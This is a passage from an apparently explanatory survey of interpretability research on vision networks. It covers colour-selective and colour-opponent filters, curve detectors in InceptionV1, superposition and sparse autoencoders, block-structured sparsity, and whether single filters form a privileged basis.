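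"Blue" might also have produced the result by itself. Fong and Vedaldi scale every vector to length 1. If the three starting vectors are roughly at right angles, their combination has length $\sqrt{3}$, and its similarity to "sky" is

$$\frac{\text{sky}\cdot\text{grass} + \text{sky}\cdot\text{blue} - \text{sky}\cdot\text{green}}{\sqrt{3}}$$

A similarity of 0.3 between "sky" and "blue" would be enough to give 0.17, even if "sky" had nothing in common with "grass" or "green". That much similarity is quite plausible, because "sky" and "blue" were in the same group when Fong and Vedaldi sorted the vectors. Listing the concepts closest to "blue" alone would be a useful control.

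Subtracting "wood" from "tree" gave a stronger result. The closest concepts were plant (0.36), flower, brush and bush, with green fifth at 0.25. This suggests that the recognisers for trees and for green give weight to some of the same conv5 filters.

Whether colours group with the objects that usually have them also depends on the task. When the weights were trained to classify whole images instead of outlining concepts, grey, white, pink, purple and blue formed their own group. Those weights may reflect what is unusual about the few images that lack one of these colours.

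### How much colour matters to a filter

With labelled photographs, it is hard to tell a filter that responds to red from one that responds to things that are usually red. Physiologists have the same problem when they record from cells in the visual system, and one of their solutions is to measure how strongly a cell's response depends on colour. Rafegas and colleagues adapted this idea into a colour selectivity index for VGG-M, the network whose averaged image patches showed coloured edges in the first layer.

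The index starts from that average, which combines up to 100 of the patches that excite a filter most. Each patch must reach at least 70% of the filter's maximum response. Rafegas and colleagues plot the colours of the averaged patch in a space with one axis for brightness and two for colour differences. They then find the direction $v$ in which the colours vary most, giving more weight to pixels on which the patches agree, and measure its angle to the brightness axis $b$:

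$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\left(\frac{b \cdot v}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

If the average shows an edge between black and white, the colours vary only in brightness, so the angle and the index are both 0. An edge between a red and a green of equal brightness gives an angle of 90° and an index of 1. Dark blue next to light yellow differs in both hue and brightness, so the index is in between. If a filter responds to patches of many different colours, their average is greyish and the index is low.

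By this measure, 40% of the filters in conv1 are colour-selective, 30% in conv2 and around 20% in the deeper layers. The number of colour-selective filters still rises with depth because the layers get larger, from about 38 of 96 filters in conv1 to 77 of 256 in conv2 and roughly 100 of 512 in each of the last three layers.

The figure for conv1 agrees well with the judgement of human raters, who described 36 of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters as colour filters. In conv5, though, they described only 12 of 256 that way, or about 5%. The two networks differ, but the raters also judged something different from what the index measures. A person who sees a filter respond to red mushrooms will probably label it "mushroom", while the index counts it as colour-selective. Rafegas and colleagues found such a filter in conv4. Most colour-selective filters in deep layers may therefore respond to a colour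 in combination with a shape or an object.

A high index shows that a filter's strongest responses depend on colour, but not that the filter is reserved for it. To test that, we would also need to vary the shape while keeping the colour constant. The index also leaves out weaker responses, which can be to quite different colours. Nor does it measure how completely a filter covers a colour, so a perfectly selective red filter may respond to only some of the shades that people call red.

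Rafegas and colleagues computed a second index, which measures how few object classes the image patches that activate a filter most strongly come from. They found essentially no class selectivity in the shallow layers. This supports the view that a first-layer filter like number 21 responds to a colour that bird feeders have rather than to bird feeders themselves.

They also tested how much VGG-M relies on colour by converting photographs to greyscale. The network's first guess was wrong for 27.5% of the images in colour and 51.1% in greyscale. Some of the increase may be due to greyscale being unfamiliar, since the network had learned from colour photographs. The result shows that colour is useful to the network, but not how many filters encode it.

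Other work describes a similar pattern across layers. Harris, Mihai and Hare, in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, cite a 2017 study by Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk as finding that sensitivity to colour is highest in early layers and gives way to sensitivity to object classes later. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, examined colour tuning in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They too began with the patches that excited each filter most, selected from 1.2 million images.

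### From opposite colours to finer hues

Rafegas and Vanrell added synthetic versions of photographs to the originals, which let them vary colour more deliberately. First-layer filters responded to pairs of opposing colours, while filters in later layers divided the circle of hues more finely, with different filters responding to different parts of it. In deeper layers, colour became strongly entangled with shape, as in filters that responded to car wheels, faces or an object surrounded by blue sky.

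Finer tuning can make a filter respond to fewer other colours but also miss more shades of its own. Suppose a layer has 24 filters, each of which responds only to a different 15° slice of the hue circle. If "red" covers 45° of the circle, three of these filters can respond to red and to no other colour, but the best of them would find only about a third of the reds, so detecting them all takes all three.

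According to Harris and colleagues, a 2018 study by Rafegas and Vanrell identified filters that respond to two opposite hues: red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green. Harris and colleagues object that a filter excited by both red and cyan may not distinguish between them. A colour-opponent filter, in the sense that physiologists use, has to be excited by one colour and inhibited by another. A filter excited by red and inhibited by cyan can serve as a detector of red, while one that responds equally to both is shared between the two colours.

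Harris and colleagues tested for inhibition directly. They showed each filter uniform images of fully saturated colour, one for every degree of the hue circle, and compared its responses with its response to a black image. A filter is colour-opponent if some hues raise its response above this baseline and others lower it. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, using striped patterns of different widths and orientations.

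Before the ReLU, a first-layer filter's response to black is the constant $b$, and its response to pure red is $w_R + b$, where $w_R$ is the sum of its red weights. Red therefore excites the filter if $w_R$ is positive and inhibits it if $w_R$ is negative, and the same applies to green and blue. By the definition, the filter is colour-opponent exactly when at least one of its three sums is positive and at least one is negative. The filter for tomatoes, with sums of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, is colour-opponent. A filter with sums of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 also responds most to red among the three primary colours, but it isn't colour-opponent because none of its sums is negative.

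### What a narrow layer does

Harris and colleagues used this test to study how the number of filters in a layer affects what they encode. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, varying the second layer from 1 to 32 filters and the number of convolutional layers after it from zero to four. They trained ten networks of each design, 300 in total.

When the second layer had only one filter, that filter was colour-opponent in nearly every network. In wider layers, up to half of the filters were not colour-opponent. But narrowing the second layer made colour-opponent filters rarer in the third layer, and the filters there were tuned to a much wider range of hues.

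Most of the colour-opponent filters were also spatially opponent, so they responded to patterns as well as to colours. This is direct evidence against the idea that filters in these networks are reserved for colour, and it doesn't depend on any labels. Overlap is expected in the narrowest networks, because all the information that reaches the later layers has to pass through one or a few filters. But it was also common in wider layers, which had more filters available to encode colour and pattern separately.

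In one network, three of the four second-layer filters were both colour-opponent and spatially opponent. The fourth responded most strongly to blue, but every other hue and every striped pattern also raised its response above the baseline. Someone who looked only at its strongest responses might mistake it for a filter reserved for blue.

The width of the layer also affected which colours the filters responded to most. In narrow layers, they mostly contrasted the extremes of the red, green and blue channels. Wide layers contained additional filters that responded most to orange-red or to blue-cyan. These filters are in the second layer, so their strongest response need not be to a corner of the colour cube. When Harris and colleagues rotated all the hues in the training images by 90°, the orange-red peak moved by exactly 90°. These filters had evidently adapted to colours that were common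 or useful in the photographs.

The most common contrast in the trained networks was between green and magenta. Harris and colleagues described it as mainly red against green in their earlier paper, so the exact pair of colours may be less reliable than the finding that opposing pairs develop.

Further experiments showed that the filters depend on what the network has to learn. When Harris and colleagues shuffled the colour channels at random for each image, most colour opponency disappeared but spatial opponency remained. Networks trained to read house numbers, a task where colour helps little, had fewer colour-opponent filters. Untrained networks had none, but this may be partly due to the test. If all the constants in a network start at zero, its response to a black image is zero, and after a ReLU no response can be lower.

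It is unclear how far the results apply to networks like AlexNet. When Harris and colleagues trained the same designs on ImageNet, the photographs AlexNet learned from, they found fewer opponent filters, and the effect of a narrow layer faded quickly as the layer got wider. However, these networks were only 5% to 20% accurate, so they had not learned the task well. Networks trained on six kinds of scene were up to 80% accurate and had many more opponent filters.

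### Colour and form in a whole layer

A layer can represent colour and form separately even if none of its individual filters does. Taylor and Xu (2021), in *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, tested for this in AlexNet and four later networks (VGG19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S). They used pictures of 50 objects, each in 12 colours of equal brightness and saturation. Each picture had two versions, one with the object's texture and one as a plain silhouette.

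For every object, Taylor and Xu recorded the responses of a whole layer to the 12 colours and calculated how similar the response patterns were for each pair of colours. These 66 similarities describe how the layer arranges the colours for that object. Taylor and Xu then compared the arrangements between objects. If a layer encodes colour independently of form, red is as close to orange on a hat as on a necklace, and the two arrangements are highly correlated. A low correlation means the form of an object changes how the layer encodes its colour.

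In all five networks, the correlations were high in early layers and fell in the middle and later ones. The same happened with simple coloured bars at 12 orientations, so the effect doesn't require complex objects. In untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, the correlations fell only slightly, so training caused most of the drop.

A network does not need to learn from consistent pairs of colours and objects, such as yellow with bananas, to combine the two. Taylor and Xu tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on images in which the style of a random painting replaced the original colours and textures. Its correlations fell at least as steeply as those of the ordinary version.

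High correlations in early layers might suggest separate filters for colour and form, but this doesn't follow. Take a layer with two filters, and let $c$ be a number that depends only on an object's colour and $s$ one that depends only on its form:

$$A = c + s, \qquad B = c - s$$

Filters $A$ and $B$ both respond to colour and form, so neither is reserved for one property. A change of colour shifts both responses by the same amount whatever the form, so the distances between colours are the same for every object. A later layer can recover the colour by adding the two responses and the form by subtracting one from the other.

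The low correlations in later layers are more informative about single filters. If every filter responded either only to colour or only to form, changing the object would leave the distances between the colours the same, apart from effects of the object's size and outline. Taylor and Xu repeated their analysis with distances instead of correlations between response patterns and got similar results. At least some filters in the later layers must therefore respond to particular combinations of colour and form. Other filters in these layers could still respond only to colour, and the results don't show whether it takes one filter or many to encode a colour.

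The correlations can fall without colour fading from the later layers. In AlexNet, the differences between the responses to different colours grew through most of the network and shrank only in the final layer, while in VGG19 they became smaller overall. In both networks, an object's form increasingly influenced how its colour was encoded.

### Where a network draws its borders

Broden's labels apply English colour names to a network that never learned them. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022) instead looks for borders between colours in the responses of ResNet-18, a network trained to classify the objects in ImageNet.

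The experiment replaced the trained network's output layer with a new one and kept the other layers fixed. The new layer learned to classify images of coloured words, where each class had words from a narrow band of hues, such as a range of reds. It was then tested on words of every hue on the circle, including those between the bands. Somewhere between two neighbouring bands, its output would switch from one class to the other.

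The location of that switch shows whether the network groups colours into categories. If the network's responses change evenly around the hue circle, the switch point should fall about halfway between the bands and move with them. If the responses change abruptly at certain hues, the switch point should stay at those hues even when the bands move. The researchers shifted the bands in small steps and repeated the procedure with four to nine classes. Many of the switch points stayed in place, and a count of their positions showed seven peaks.

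The borders weren't perfectly stable. To judge how categorical the results were, the researchers simulated one network with fixed categories and another whose borders moved with the bands. The real network's distribution of shifts overlapped by 74% with the first simulation and by 48% with the second, and differed significantly from both. This suggests that the network does have colour categories, but that they are somewhat blurred.

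A second method gave nearly the same borders. It started from random sets of seven borders and kept those that allowed a new output layer to learn quickly. The two methods clearly disagreed only on the border between green and turquoise, where the first had found no sharp peak. Ten people who matched colours in a similar task placed their borders in largely the same positions.

Object recognition seems to have contributed to these categories. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on the same images but only to tell natural scenes from artificial ones, its borders no longer resembled the human ones. The distribution of colours in the photographs may also explain part of the result, since an algorithm that grouped those colours efficiently produced some similar borders.

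For AlexNet, this makes it less likely that English colour names divide colours differently from the network, at least for saturated hues in a late layer. The experiment used a hue circle that does not include grey, brown or pink, and it tested a different network.

The borders don't measure completeness or exclusivity, because the new output layer took all the features of the final layer as input. The same borders could come from seven filters that each respond to one range of hues, or from hundreds of broadly tuned filters whose combined responses change fastest at the seven borders.

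## Do edges and curves follow the same pattern as colour?

A curve can face any direction, just as a hue can lie anywhere on the colour circle, and a layer has a limited number of filters to cover the range. Curves are easier to study in one respect, because they can be described by an angle instead of by English names. The best-studied example is InceptionV1, where single filters seemed to detect curves cleanly. Later work on the same network found more curve detectors that exist only as combinations of filters, and a preprint from June 2026 treats both kinds as parts of one continuous structure.

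### Ten filters for curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten filters in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each filter responds most to curves in a particular orientation, and its response fades as the curve rotates away from it. Researchers disagreed about whether filters detect anything people can describe, and curves seemed a good test case because they are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than the edges that first-layer filters detect. Layer 3b is also close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace how each filter works.

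Cammarata and colleagues first generated the images that activate each filter most strongly. These images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. But a filter can also respond more weakly to other things that such images don't show, so the researchers also examined the full range of responses to photographs, mainly for filter 379.

This filter fires in about 11% of cases. It responds most strongly to clear curves at its preferred orientation, and weakly to curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines and curves turned about 45° leave it near its firing threshold, and curves turned further inhibit it most. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the filter's responses. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the filter's output, measured by the strength and frequency of its responses. Some of the other images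 that excited the filter turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed.

These results are better evidence of what a response indicates than of how many curves the filter misses. Strong responses are so rare that, according to the hand labels, most curves produced a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors, so they did not calculate what share of all curves the filter finds. The 0.5% threshold that Fong and Vedaldi used for AlexNet would reduce that share further, because it would discard about 95% of the cases in which filter 379 fires.

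Photographs don't come with measured angles, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves of every orientation and many radii. Some of these simple drawings raised a filter's response 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The filters responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and adding colour or filling the interior made little difference. They also responded to straight edges, but only within a narrow band of orientations, and to angles, more strongly when the angles were rounder. The filters are far from precise, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift their response by several standard deviations.

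In a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers built a small network by hand, using the ideas they had found in the trained weights. Its curve filters responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This suggests that the researchers understood how the filters work as well as what excites them, which makes it stronger evidence than a label.

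A curve filter therefore seems close to exclusive, and Cammarata and colleagues argue that any second function must be rare. But no single filter encodes curves completely, and even the ten together leave two large gaps on one side of the circle of orientations and smaller ones on the other. The layer also contains double-curve filters, which help fill the gaps by responding to curves at two very different orientations. These filters are not exclusive, because a response doesn't show which of the two curves is present.

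The curve filters respond to curves regardless of colour, unlike the first layer, where no filter can detect edges independently of colour. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows how later layers of InceptionV1 can achieve this independence. A filter for horizontal lines receives positive weights from filters that detect a horizontal boundary between two colours, whatever the colours are, and negative weights from filters for vertical colour boundaries. The colour filters therefore help the network recognise shapes as well as colours, even if they respond only to colour.

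### Storing more features than filters

The superposition hypothesis could explain why some filters respond to two unrelated things. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern of responses across a layer's filters, and the directions overlap so that the layer can represent more features than it has filters.

Two filters can store three features in this way, if we take their responses before the ReLU so that they can be negative. Let the features have the directions

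$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To read off a feature, we multiply the two responses by the numbers in its direction, add the products and replace a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the sums are 1, −½ and −½, so we correctly read 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present, the sums are ½, ½ and −1, so we read the right two features but at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and we read 0 for all three. Superposition therefore requires features that rarely occur together, the condition Hinton and colleagues set for coarse coding.

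A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without knowing in advance what the features are. It is a small network that rewrites the layer's responses $x$ at one position of the image as a sum of directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i(x)$, none of them negative:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions, the constant $b$ and the rule for computing the strengths, so as to keep the following loss small:

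$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero and leaves only a few directions to describe each position. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ and the number of directions, and both affect how finely the autoencoder divides what it finds.

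### Curves where no filter responds

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers, with two to eight times as many directions as filters. In 3b, some directions closely matched the known curve filters, and others responded to drawn curves at orientations in the gaps between those filters. As with colours in AlexNet, a weighted combination detects something no single filter detects well. However, there is no score to compare with the fourfold gain, because Broden doesn't label curves by orientation.

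Gorton also decomposed a double-curve filter, number 359. The three directions with the largest weights on it were two single-curve detectors and another double-curve detector. The third could have been a failure of the autoencoder, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$. The double-curve direction became weaker and the single-curve directions stronger. This fits the view that the filter holds two features in superposition, but it also means that the answer depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

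One of Gorton's examples is filter 44 in the second layer, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify. The autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at various orientations, contrasts between colours, and edge patterns. So at least one early filter in InceptionV1 helps encode both colour and shape, as did most of the colour-opponent filters in the small networks of Harris and colleagues. Gorton makes no systematic claim about how common such cases are.

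Curve detectors appear in vision transformers as well as in a network from 2014. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them among the transformers' learned features and uses drawn curves of varying angle and curvature to measure which orientations each detector responds to most strongly.

Some of the directions an autoencoder finds may not be features the network stores separately. If two neighbouring filters respond to overlapping ranges of orientation, the sum of their responses can be largest halfway between their preferred orientations. The sum can then detect that intermediate orientation, even if training never produced anything specifically for it.

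### Which filters a feature uses

From 3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 consists of parallel branches. Filters in different branches cover patches of different sizes, such as 1 × 1, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 positions of the previous layer, and the network joins their outputs. When one branch concentrates on one kind of feature, researchers call this branch specialisation. Branch specialisation roughly shows how widely a network spreads a feature over its filters.

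Gorton first trained an autoencoder on only the 5 × 5 branch of 3b, assuming that the network would keep each feature on the branch with the most suitable filter size. A later autoencoder, trained on the whole layer, showed that this assumption was too simple. The direction most concentrated on the 5 × 5 branch had about 80% of its positive weight there, while others had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so their reputation as clean single filters may partly reflect the choice of example. Many other features in the layer appear to be spread across branches.

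In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) extended the analysis to the middle layers, 4a to 4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest directions at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising the total strength. The 5 × 5 branches tended to specialise in complex geometric shapes in 4a, animals in particular poses or positions in 4b, and particular species in 4d and 4e. Directions for colours in 4d had much of their weight on the 1 × 1 branch. This makes sense because a 1 × 1 filter combines responses at a single position, and detecting colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring positions.

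That is weak evidence about how local the code for colour is. A branch contains many filters, so a colour can be concentrated on one branch and still depend on dozens of those filters. Bozoukov also trained only on the ten positions in each image with the strongest overall responses, which leaves out most backgrounds. The omitted positions probably include a disproportionate share of plain areas of colour, such as sky and walls.

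### One block for every orientation

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the curve filters and Gorton's directions are both parts of a single structure, in which orientation varies continuously. On this view, the autoencoder produces many separate curve detectors because its training penalises every direction it uses. Describing a curve's orientation exactly takes several directions at once, while using one direction for each narrow range of orientations is less exact but incurs a smaller penalty. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling, and found that autoencoders often mix it with the other solution, using a small fixed group of directions to cover the whole range.

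Fel and colleagues therefore change what the method pays for. Their version groups directions into blocks and charges for each block, however many of its directions it uses. For curves, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the learned directions into blocks of 16, with all the directions in a block at right angles to one another.
2. For the layer's responses at one position, compute 16 coordinates in each block, which may be positive or negative.
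3. Keep the few blocks whose coordinates have the greatest overall length, and set all the others to zero.
4. Add up what the remaining blocks contribute, compare the sum with the original responses, and adjust the directions to reduce the squared error.

The length of a block's coordinate vector indicates whether a concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which variety. With one direction per block, the method reduces to an autoencoder that allows negative strengths.

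Grouping also shortens the description. Suppose a feature needs three of 30 directions. There are 4,060 possible combinations, so naming the right one takes about 12 bits. If the directions come in ten fixed blocks of three, naming the right block takes only 3.3 bits.

Trained on InceptionV1, one block was active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues then measured how its contribution $m$ changes as a drawn curve turns through an angle $\theta$, and separated the change into components that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

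$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(p_\omega \cos \omega\theta + q_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

$p_\omega$ and $q_\omega$ are each a list of 16 numbers, and each pair defines a plane within the block. As the curve makes one full turn, the first component goes once around its plane, so every orientation has a different position. The second goes around twice, so it takes the same value for curves 180° apart. The third repeats every 120°. The three components explain 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total.

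### Are the extra components real?

Any repeating response can be written as a sum of such components, so noise could produce the second and third. To test this, Fel and colleagues kept the first component of the network's responses to curves and replaced everything else with random noise of the same total variance. They passed the result through the same block and repeated this 200 times. Because the block is active at every orientation, it acts as a fixed weighted sum here and can't create new components. The table shows the share of variance in each of the first four components. The bottom two rows are calculations for idealised filters, not published measurements.

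| Response to a turning curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's own responses | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block's reconstruction | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Null: first component only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null: first component plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Calculated: sine wave after a ReLU | 84% | 15% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Calculated: bell-shaped response | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

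The noise produces almost nothing in any single higher component, so those components come from InceptionV1. But they may not reveal anything beyond a set of separate detectors, because any response that isn't a perfect sine wave has higher components. Even a filter whose response follows a sine wave has 15% of its variance in the second component after the ReLU cuts off the negative half.

The last row assumes a family of separate filters, each with the same bell-shaped response around its own preferred orientation. The shares then depend only on the width of the bell, not on the number of filters or their spacing. With a standard deviation of 20°, a filter's response falls to 8% of its maximum when a curve is turned 45° from the preferred orientation, which is roughly the angle at which filter 379 stops firing. This width gives shares close to those of InceptionV1's responses, so the extra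 components may mostly reflect how narrowly the filters respond.

The block's reconstruction is also smoother than the network's responses, because it gives more weight to the first component and less to the second and third. Fel and colleagues don't report how much of the total response to curves the block reproduces.

Fel and colleagues suggest that the second component explains why some families of filters in InceptionV1 respond in the same way after a half turn. Olah and colleagues had attributed this to the symmetry of the pattern, since a straight line looks the same when turned by 180°. The two explanations are compatible. Curve filters in the layers before 3b also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which would strengthen the second component. But showing that later filters use this component would require removing it and checking whether those filters change, and Fel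 and colleagues report no such experiment on InceptionV1.

The method assumes that a layer's responses are the sum of a few active concepts, that each concept can vary continuously but stays within a small flat space, and that every concept can be given a block of the same size. On artificial data built to fit the first two assumptions, the best-matching single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the underlying shapes, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but Fel and colleagues call those assumptions a hypothesis about real networks.

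Their evidence from a real network comes from DINOv3, a 2025 image model that learned without labels. Blocks of two to four directions described its responses in fewer bits than single directions did, and even when blocks could use more dimensions, they used about three on average. The researchers are more confident in the overall trend than in the exact numbers. The curve block is much larger, with 16 directions. That is more than the ten filters whose responses it is supposed to unify, although six dimensions are enough for the first three components.

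### A small space instead of one filter or one sum

The comparison for colours in AlexNet was between detecting a concept with one filter and detecting it with one weighted sum of filters. The work on curves adds a third possibility, that several filters together span a small space and the feature varies continuously within it.

The simplest version has two signed measurements of a curve's orientation, $A = \cos\theta$ and $B = \sin\theta$. Each takes a pair of opposite filters, so the layer needs four. From these, a later layer can build a detector for any orientation $\varphi$ it likes:

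$$\cos\varphi \cdot A + \sin\varphi \cdot B = \cos(\theta - \varphi)$$

The result is largest when the curve's orientation equals $\varphi$. No filter peaks at 20° or 70°, but the layer still represents curves at those orientations. Depending on its settings, an autoencoder might find six detectors in this layer or sixty, and each would respond reliably to its own range of curves. Two numbers determine all of these detectors, so it would be misleading to conclude that the layer stores six or sixty features.

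If a layer stored each orientation separately, an orientation without its own filter would be one the layer had failed to learn or had encoded in superposition. In a continuous space, the filters act more like axes, and their combined responses can represent orientations that have no filter of their own. A named category such as "red" or "facing left" would then be a region of the space. One weighted sum with a threshold might match that region well or badly, depending on its shape.

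The real curve filters lie between this example and a set of separate detectors. They overlap enough for combinations to fill the gaps between them, but they respond too narrowly for two numbers to describe them.

### Is hue a space of this kind?

Hue is circular too, and InceptionV1 has families of hue filters that resemble its curve family. Olah and colleagues describe filters that respond to one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposing hue around it. Versions for different hues appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Between two such layers, each filter receives positive weights from filters for the same hue and tends to receive negative weights from filters for slightly different hues. The researchers chose these examples because their connections are simple, and other filters respond to broader ranges, such as yellow to red. A regular family like this could span one continuous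 space, but they didn't test this.

In the first layer, a filter's response to a uniform colour depends on three sums of its weights, so before the ReLU, the responses of all the filters together can vary in only three dimensions, whatever the network has learned. For the tomato filter, $R - (G+B)/2$, the first component accounts for 99.8% of the variance around the circle of saturated hues. A continuous space of hues in this layer would mostly reflect how digital images store colour. A result from later layers would be more informative, because Rafegas and Vanrell found filters there that respond to narrower ranges of hue.

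Hue may also be harder to isolate than orientation. Olah and colleagues point out that swapping the two hues of a colour-contrast filter has the same effect as rotating the filter by 180°. Hue and orientation are therefore partly interchangeable in these filters, so a block that covered them would have to contain both properties.

The clearest evidence of a continuous space for hue comes from a language model. Bhalla and colleagues examined how Llama-3.1-8B responds to sentences that differ only in the colour they mention, and found the colours arranged on a curved surface, with hue running in a circle and lightness as a further dimension. This model processes only text, so the arrangement reflects how people write about colours. The nearest result in an image model concerns brightness. When Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun, one block in DINOv3 varied with the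 amount of light reaching the object and another with the cast shadows.

Neither group tests whether one block covers all hues in an image network, so we don't yet know whether the result for curves applies to colour. Finding separate hue detectors wouldn't settle this, because a sparse method can divide a continuous range of colours into separate hues even without a trained network. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applied sparse coding, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, directly to the colours of natural scenes, which vary continuously. It found separate directions for different hues, and their positions shifted as the number of directions rose from four to eight.

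## Is a single filter a better unit of analysis than any other direction?

A filter is one of infinitely many directions in a layer's space of responses. If recognising red takes a combination of filters, another set of directions might describe the layer just as well, and labels on single filters would be no more meaningful than labels on any other direction. Experiments on AlexNet's conv5 suggest that single filters are more meaningful than arbitrary directions, because they match people's concepts much better than random mixtures of filters do. Mixtures trained for a concept usually match it better still. But the experiments took random mixtures only from that late layer, and most of AlexNet's colour filters are in earlier layers.

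### Random mixtures that look meaningful

A common way to find out what a filter responds to is to look at the images that excite it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random mixtures. They gave every filter in a layer a random weight and looked for the images $x'$ with the largest weighted sum:

$$x' = \arg\max_x \,\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$$

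Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's responses to image $x$, and $v$ is the list of weights. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the usual search for a single filter.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that scored highest on one random mixture of filter responses were nearly all 2s with a loop at the lower left. Random mixtures of AlexNet's responses also picked out photographs that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single filters were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space of responses as a whole.

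The evidence for this was a few rows of top images, which the researchers judged by eye. Such images can look alike for almost any direction. If $v$ has length 1, then for any two images $x$ and $y$,

$$\left|\langle \phi(x), v\rangle - \langle \phi(y), v\rangle\right| \le \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert$$

Two images that produce similar responses in the layer get similar scores in every direction. If one looped 2 gets the top score in a direction, other looped 2s tend to score highly too. When the top-scoring images look alike, this may therefore show that the layer groups similar images together, but it does not show that the direction means anything. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how the layer behaves on the rest of the images.

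### Rotating conv5

Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that a layer's units match, instead of judging the units by eye. If random directions are as meaningful as single filters, as Szegedy and colleagues believed, then replacing all the filters with random directions should change which concepts are matched, but not how many. If training aligns individual filters with concepts, the number should fall.

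They tested this on the 256 filters in conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes:

1. Fill a table of 256 × 256 cells with random numbers and adjust its rows until each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. The result is a random rotation $Q$.
2. At every position of every image, replace the 256 responses with 256 weighted sums, using one row of $Q$ as the weights for each sum.
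3. Score each sum against Broden's labels as if it were a filter, with its own firing threshold.
4. Count the different concepts that at least one sum detects.

The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further with larger rotations. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on scenes and on objects, and the number dropped in both.

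Two filters are enough to show the problem. Suppose filter $A$ responds only to red and filter $B$ only to green, and we rotate the pair by 45°.

| Pixel | A | B | (A + B)/√2 | (B − A)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Any other colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first sum responds equally to red and green. The second still detects green, but no unit now has its highest responses on red alone. With 256 filters, the mixing is much more thorough because each filter's weight in a sum is typically about a sixteenth.

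The rotation loses no information. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, the rotated responses are $r = Qf(x)$, and undoing the rotation gives the same result as before:

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} r)$$

This proves that a suitable next layer exists, but not that training would produce it. To test that, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained the layers above them from scratch, once on the original responses and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original responses and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so later layers can evidently learn to use either version about equally well.

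The rotation test avoids one weakness of the Net2Vec comparison. Each filter and each random mixture marks 0.5% of positions, so the ceiling on coverage affects both equally. But the 80% figure depends on the cut-off of 0.04. If most detectors scored only just above that cut-off, a modest drop in scores would remove many of them from the count.

The results also help explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Zhou and colleagues found that some of the best mixtures in the rotated layer, such as one for heads, had top images that looked highly consistent. Over the whole collection, though, the mixture for heads matched the label less well than the best single filter did, a difference that can't be seen from the top images alone.

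### Why the filter axes can be special

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) asks whether networks have a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that matters more than others. It starts from a network with two layers and no ReLU. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the layers, then

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{\mathsf T})(Q W_1)\,x$$

for any rotation $Q$. The rotated network computes exactly the same function, so its output gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

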